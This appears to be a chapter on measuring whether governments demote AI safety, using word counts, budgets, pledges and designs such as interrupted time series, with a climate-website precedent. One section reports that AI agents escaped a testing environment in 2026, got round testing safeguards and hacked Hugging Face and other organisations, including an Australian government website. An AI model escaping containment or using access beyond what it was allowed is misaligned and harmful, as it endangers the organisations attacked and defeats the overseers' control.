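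Canada's figures are easier to compare because they come from one package. In its April 2024 budget, the Canadian government promised C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute's money is 2 per cent of the package, or about C$10 million a year if spread evenly. The share was already this small between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, when safety language was at its peak, so a low share in a later Canadian budget would not be evidence of demotion.

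### Do speeches predict budgets?

Political scientists have studied whether governments' words predict their spending, though on much larger subjects than AI safety. Ian Budge and Richard Hofferbert (1990) compared the share of American party platforms given to each subject with the share of the federal budget it later received, and reported strong links from 1948 to 1985. Gary King and Michael Laver (1993) reproduced the results, then reanalysed the data and found that platforms had little or no effect on spending. Budge and Hofferbert, with Michael McDonald, defended their findings.

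A large part of the difficulty is that this year's budget usually looks like last year's. To see whether words add anything, a researcher can fit

$$S_t = a + c\,S_{t-1} + b\,E_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $S_t$ is a subject's share of spending in year $t$, $E_t$ is its share of the government's text and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. If $b$ is close to zero, a budget forecast based on last year's figure gains nothing from the speeches. Britain has too few years of AI safety budgets to estimate this, and four of them are an identical £60 million in the October 2025 plan.

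Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started the Policy Agendas Project in 1993 to measure political attention over long periods. Its coders assign American congressional hearings, laws and parts of presidents' speeches to about 20 major topics, such as health or defence. Researchers have since built matching datasets for other countries. Because people code the subject of each item, changes in vocabulary affect the results much less than they would affect a word count. But AI safety has no major topic of its own, so material about it could be coded under technology, defence or crime.

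*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) applies the project's approach to yearly changes in spending across several countries. Most changes were very small, but huge jumps were far more common than a bell curve would predict. Jones and colleagues argue that policymakers can attend to only a few subjects at once, so most budgets barely move until something forces a subject onto the agenda. The British institute's flat plan, followed by £120 million after a summer of AI incidents, fits this pattern. One institute is weak evidence for a general law, but the pattern across countries is a good reason not to read much into a flat budget.

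The link between words and legislation seems stronger. Shaun Bevan, Peter John and Will Jennings (2011) compared the topics of the speech in which the British monarch announces the government's plans with the topics of the Acts that Parliament passed, and found that the Acts reflected the speech. This is partly because the speech lists bills that ministers already intend to introduce. The link can still fail, as it did with Labour's promise of AI legislation in the King's Speech of July 2024.

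Specific promises are a better guide to what a government will do than emphasis is. Robert Thomson and colleagues (2017) checked more than 20,000 election pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries and found that many governing parties kept a large share of them, especially when they governed alone. The researchers counted only pledges that someone could later check. A sum of money for a named body is easier to check than a minister's remark about safety, so the £120 million is a better guide to what Britain will do than the speeches that came with it. The first Estimates to cover 2027–28 should show how much of that money the institute will get that year.

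## How can analysts test rival explanations for a change in language?

A government may use safety words less often because it has demoted safety, but there are at least four other possible explanations. Officials may have substituted one word for another, as Britain did when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. The work may have become routine, since ministers give a speech to launch a testing institute but not for every year it stays open. The mix of documents or signatories may have changed, as it did between the Paris statement of 2025 and the Paris Call. Or officials may be continuing the work while deliberately avoiding a word that would start a quarrel with an ally, a party or a president.

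Each explanation predicts something different about mandates, money, staff and law. In the table, bold marks the observations that best distinguish one explanation from the rest.

| Explanation | Words | Mandates | Money | Staff | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real demotion | Safety terms fall and nothing replaces them | Tasks disappear | **Falls after inflation** | **Posts close** | Bills stall, duties lapse |
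| Substitution | **Another term rises in the same passages** | Same tasks, new labels | Steady | Steady | Same duties, new labels |
| Routine | Gradual fall in speeches and press releases | Unchanged | Steady, inside the ordinary budget | Steady | **Duties already in force** |
| Different mix | **No fall once author and type of text are the same** | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
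| Deliberate silence | **Sudden fall in public texts but not in technical ones** | Vaguer, or unpublished | Steady, under a dull heading | Steady, but wary of the word | No new bills, because a bill needs a public argument |

The fall in safety words can't settle which explanation is right, because all five predict it. An observation helps only if one explanation makes it more likely than another does, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

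$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

Analysts can test rival explanations by comparing how likely each one makes a given observation. Suppose an analyst thinks real demotion and word substitution equally likely, then learns that the government has cut its safety institute's budget by a third. She judges that a cut that large would follow 60 per cent of real demotions but only 10 per cent of substitutions. Because the cut is six times as likely under demotion, the odds move from 1:1 to 6:1 in its favour. If both explanations make a fall in the use of "safety" 90 per cent likely, seeing that fall leaves the odds unchanged. The percentages are guesses, but writing them down lets critics challenge them.

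The hardest explanations to tell apart are that safety work has become routine and that ministers are deliberately silent about it, since in both cases the work continues while ministers talk about it less. Timing helps, because announcements about a routine programme should gradually become less frequent as it ages, whoever is in power, while deliberate silence should begin soon after a political change and may end just as quickly. Answers to parliamentary questions about AI safety also help, because a minister who sees testing as routine will answer plainly, while one who is avoiding the word "safety" will talk about something else.

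Budgets are the best evidence of a real demotion of safety, but they change slowly. Governments plan spending several years ahead, so a steady budget in the first year after a change of government is weak evidence of the new ministers' priorities.

### Research designs and what they assume

The simplest design compares texts by the same author over time. It assumes that the occasions are alike and that the named author chose the words. Kratsios is a useful US case because he had already rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. In September, after the summer's incidents, he said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). His position hadn't changed, although he now mentioned the worries. But he probably didn't choose the position himself, since Trump had told the UN General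 Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

The host of a meeting is a poor guide to who wrote its declaration. Macron hosted both Paris meetings, but India co-organised the first, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

An interrupted time series fits a trend to the texts published before a dated event and looks for a break afterwards:

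$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$Y_t$ is the term rate at time $t$, $t_0$ is the date of the event, and $D_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 after it. $\beta_1$ is the existing trend, $\beta_2$ a sudden jump and $\beta_3$ a change in the trend. The design assumes that the old trend would have continued without the event, that nothing else relevant happened at the same time, and that nobody changed their language in anticipation.

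The summit declarations badly violate the first of these assumptions. The rate for "risk" fell from 15.9 per 1,000 words to 5.9, 1.3 and then 0 over the four texts up to New Delhi. A straight line through those rates, extended to November 2026, predicts an impossible rate of about −7, so the Paris Call's rate of 14.8 would count as a jump of about 22. With only one text after the event, analysts also can't tell a jump from the start of a new trend.

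A comparison country can stand in for the missing trend. The analyst takes the change in country $A$, which had the event, and subtracts the change over the same period in country $B$, which did not:

$$\hat\delta = (Y^{A}_{2} - Y^{A}_{1}) - (Y^{B}_{2} - Y^{B}_{1})$$

If the rate rises from 4 to 7 in country $A$ and from 4 to 5 in country $B$, the estimated effect is 2. This assumes that the two countries' language would otherwise have changed in parallel, and that the event did not affect country $B$. The second assumption is hard to meet because news of an AI incident spreads between countries within hours.

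Analysts who write down each explanation's predictions before counting can't fit an explanation to whatever they find, which fixing the dictionary in advance doesn't prevent. This works only if they haven't already seen the texts, and few people who study AI policy haven't read the summit declarations, so it is safer to make predictions about texts that governments have yet to write. If the Paris Call reflects a wider change of mind, "risk" should return in the declaration from the Geneva summit in 2027, even if it has 90 signatories. If the strong wording came from a small group of like-minded governments, the Geneva text should look more like New Delhi's. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will provide another test. According to Borenstein and Peltz, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would put control of AI at the heart of its presidency.

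All of these designs need more documents than the summits provide. The rise in the rate for "risk" from New Delhi to the Paris Call is the largest of the four changes between successive declarations, but the last change would be the largest a quarter of the time by chance alone. To get more data, analysts can collect many texts by the same people, such as a minister's speeches and written answers for every month of a year. Those texts would repeat stock paragraphs, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent texts.

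### Did the incidents of 2026 change the language?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 21 September the leaders of Finland, Norway and other countries called for control of frontier models.

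Two days later, France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Council about the attack. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we could lose control of the future to AI". The same day, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June. The Paris Call followed on 9 November.

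The Paris Call doesn't mention the July attack, although Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed it. The documentary link is the September call, which has a passage on AI systems that had got round testing safeguards. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) connected that passage to the Hugging Face breach. In Paris, governments and companies then named both the September call and the Security Council meeting among the efforts that had laid the groundwork for theirs. Macron wrote that day that people had "already seen" the risks (*On l'a déjà vu*), in a post quoted by Stanciuc, but he didn't say where.

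Some of the wording closely fits the incidents. The developers' promise about shutting models down covers training and internal use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, not in a commercial product. In the Dutch government's copy, the signatories also want to share information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which fairly describes what happened in July. A general rise in concern would be unlikely to produce such specific phrases. But they don't prove that the incidents caused the wording, because safety researchers were already asking for controls on internal use, and governments had agreed at Seoul in 2024 to work on monitoring safety incidents.

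The timing weakens the case that the attack alone explains the change. ABC Color reported that the Paris meeting continued contacts that political leaders and AI companies had at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, before the attack. So the incidents can't explain why France began talking to the companies about AI, though they may explain why the eventual text was so concerned with incidents.

Warnings about AI also multiplied in the weeks before the September call. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Days later Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development. An interrupted time series with its break in July would attribute the effect of these warnings to the hacking. Some of the warnings may have been reactions to the hacking, which would make them part of its effect, but analysts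 can't tell which ones from a word count.

The Security Council also debated AI in September 2025, which allows a rough year-on-year comparison. *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that humanity's fate could not be left to an algorithm and asked for a ban on weapons that kill without human control. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that David Lammy, speaking for Britain, described the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation in armed conflict, as well as AI's promise for peace. The word "risk" probably appears often in both years' debates, but the harms that speakers described shifted from weapons and disinformation towards AI systems that escape their makers' control. Part of that shift comes from a change in who spoke, since the heads of the AI companies took part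 in 2026.

News of the attack reached every country, so there is no clean comparison group. Analysts can instead compare governments by how directly the incidents affected them. Australia had a breach of its own, and Albanese endorsed the September call, but Australia is not on any list of the Paris Call's signatories. The companies whose agents did the hacking are based in the United States, and Kratsios did not change his position. Neither case suggests that closer exposure simply produces stronger language.

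People also drew different conclusions from the incidents. Delangue told the Security Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The leaders who signed the September call saw the attack as a reason for control, while the company that was attacked saw it partly as a reason for capable models that defenders can use freely.

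The choice of signatories is the strongest rival explanation to the incidents. Of the six governments confirmed as signatories in Paris, all but France, the host, had endorsed the September call seven weeks earlier. An analyst who treated the two texts as independent signs of a return to safety language would therefore count the same five governments twice.

The incidents probably shaped the Paris Call's passages on incident reporting and internal use, and helped persuade governments to sign. There is much less reason to think they caused the whole rise in the use of "risk" since New Delhi, because the signatories were so different.

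### A precedent: climate words on American websites

The closest precedent for measuring demotion by counting words comes from the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of researchers who monitor American government websites. In 2019 it compared 5,301 federal web pages as they stood in 2016, before Trump's first presidency, and in 2018. Mentions of "climate change" had fallen by a quarter, from 6,552 to 4,912, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Environmental Data and Governance Initiative EDGI releases new report* (2019). "Climate change", "clean energy" and "adaptation" together fell by 26 per cent, while "energy independence", "resilience" and "sustainability" together rose by 26 per cent, according to infoDOCKET's *Altering Access* (2019). The matching percentages don't show that one group of words replaced the other, because the groups started from different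 totals and may have changed on different pages.

*Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020* (Nost, Gehrke and colleagues, 2021) compared archived copies of web pages from the first half of 2016 with copies from the first half of 2020. Of about 40,000 addresses, 8,813 had copies from both periods. A program counted 13 terms in each pair of copies, skipping menus and footers so that repeated links would not inflate the totals. Use of "climate change" fell by 38 per cent.

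They started from early 2016 because officials began changing their language as soon as Trump won the election that November. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, renamed its Climate Ready Water Utilities programme "Creating Resilient Water Utilities". A baseline from December 2016 would have included some of the change they wanted to measure. An analyst of AI safety language in the United States should likewise start before the November 2024 election, not on the day Trump took office.

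To test whether "resilience" had replaced "climate change", Nost and colleagues looked at the 186 pages that had used both terms in 2016. On about 40 of them (21.5 per cent), "climate change" became rarer and "resilience" more common. Both terms declined on 89 pages, in many cases because the EPA had taken down its whole climate directory, so removal was more common than substitution.

They also wrote down roughly which terms they expected to fall or rise, then compared departments run by cabinet members with other agencies. The predicted order held for the cabinet departments and the EPA but not for the other agencies, where average changes were close to zero. This is similar to a comparison with an unaffected country and suggests that closeness to the president mattered. The predictions were not fully independent of the data, since they came from the group's own weekly monitoring of pages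 on the same list.

Several of the counts are misleading if read as measures of policy. The Federal Register used "climate change" more often in 2020 than in 2016 because officials have to refer to a rule when they propose to repeal it, so dismantling climate policy raised the count. Repealing an AI law would likewise raise the count of "safety". On one EPA page, much of the fall in uses of "hydraulic fracturing" came from shortening the link "Hydraulic Fracturing Study Fact Sheets" to "Fact Sheets". The sample also missed new pages, so it understated the growth of the administration's preferred terms.

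The climate record gives some support for using word counts as an early signal of policy change. The EPA removed its websites on the Clean Power Plan, which limited power-station emissions, and on the Clean Water Rule more than two years before it repealed either rule. EDGI's *New Report Analyzes Changes to Climate Topics* called the disappearing vocabulary a clear policy indicator, in line with the withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. But EDGI already knew about that withdrawal when it interpreted the words. Nost and colleagues were more cautious and said they weren't offering a causal explanation for officials' changes to the pages.

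Analysts could also learn little about research from the counts. A year into Trump's first term, Gretchen Gehrke of EDGI said in WGBH's *Climate change information disappears from federal websites in pervasive systematic scrubbing* (2018) that no data had disappeared from public access. Officials had rewritten text for the public but left the data alone. Some removals were not political. The National Park Service alarmed scientists when it took down 92 parks' climate plans in 2017, but it later restored the plans in a form that met accessibility rules.

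Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025) reported that the group counted 632 important website changes in the first 100 days of that term, compared with 371 in the same period of the first, although it had begun the second term with fewer volunteers. Analysts can't use these figures to extend the earlier series because they count edited pages rather than words.

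### Work that continues without publicity

The US Department of Agriculture deliberately kept its climate change research out of news releases during Trump's first term. Its scientists continued the research throughout, and their work stayed on pages deep in the department's website. An analyst who counted only news releases would have concluded that the research had stopped.

Staff sometimes censor themselves. In a 2018 survey cited by Nost and colleagues, 31 per cent of respondents at the EPA and 26 per cent at the Department of the Interior agreed that they avoided working on climate change or using the term in their work. The question combined two of the five explanations, because someone who had dropped the research and someone who had only relabelled it would both have agreed. A survey of staff at an AI safety institute should ask separately whether they avoid working on safety and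 whether they avoid using the term.

Companies do something similar, known as greenhushing. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies and reported that roughly a quarter had set science-based emissions targets they did not plan to publicise. Companies may stay quiet to avoid accusations of exaggeration, and officials may do so to protect their budgets, but in both cases a drop in how often they mention the work is weak evidence that they are doing less of it.

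AI safety staff in the United States had similar reasons for caution after the vice president dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Technical documents are the best place to look for work that officials no longer advertise, because researchers need precise terms to explain what they tested. This method fails when officials stop publishing technical documents as well, as the American centre largely had by August 2026.

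### How drafters could game an index

If someone published an annual index of safety language and newspapers ranked governments by it, drafters would have a reason to raise their score. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Word counts are especially vulnerable because drafters can easily add words.

Inserting "safety" ten times into the New Delhi declaration would raise its rate from zero to 10.8 per 1,000 words, slightly above Bletchley's, without creating any obligations. Drafters could also raise the rate by cutting other material, by putting "safety" in the names of programmes, which officials would then have to repeat, or by attaching a technical annex like Seoul's. Ministers who wanted to impress investors could remove the word from a plan without changing its funding.

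Monitoring can itself affect what officials publish. An EPA employee told a reporter that "no one is willing to touch the website", for fear of news stories about the changes. Nost and colleagues count this as anecdotal evidence that their monitoring deterred further removals, which was partly its purpose. But this deterrence makes measurement less reliable, because pages that officials leave up out of fear keep the count steady without reflecting anyone's priorities. Outdated promises can also stay online. More than a year after the EPA withdrew its climate directory, a help page still told visitors that the agency was updating the material.

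An analyst could keep her dictionary secret at first and still let others check her work later. She would publish a cryptographic hash of the dictionary, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and release the file itself once the texts are out. Readers could then confirm that she chose the words before she saw the results. The secrecy would last only one round, so she would need new terms for the next one and would have to publish the old count alongside the new.

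Drafters would find it harder to game a count of commitments than a count of words. They can add "safety" to any sentence without committing the government to anything, but if they add a deadline, a named official or a sum of money, an opposition politician can ask about it the following year.
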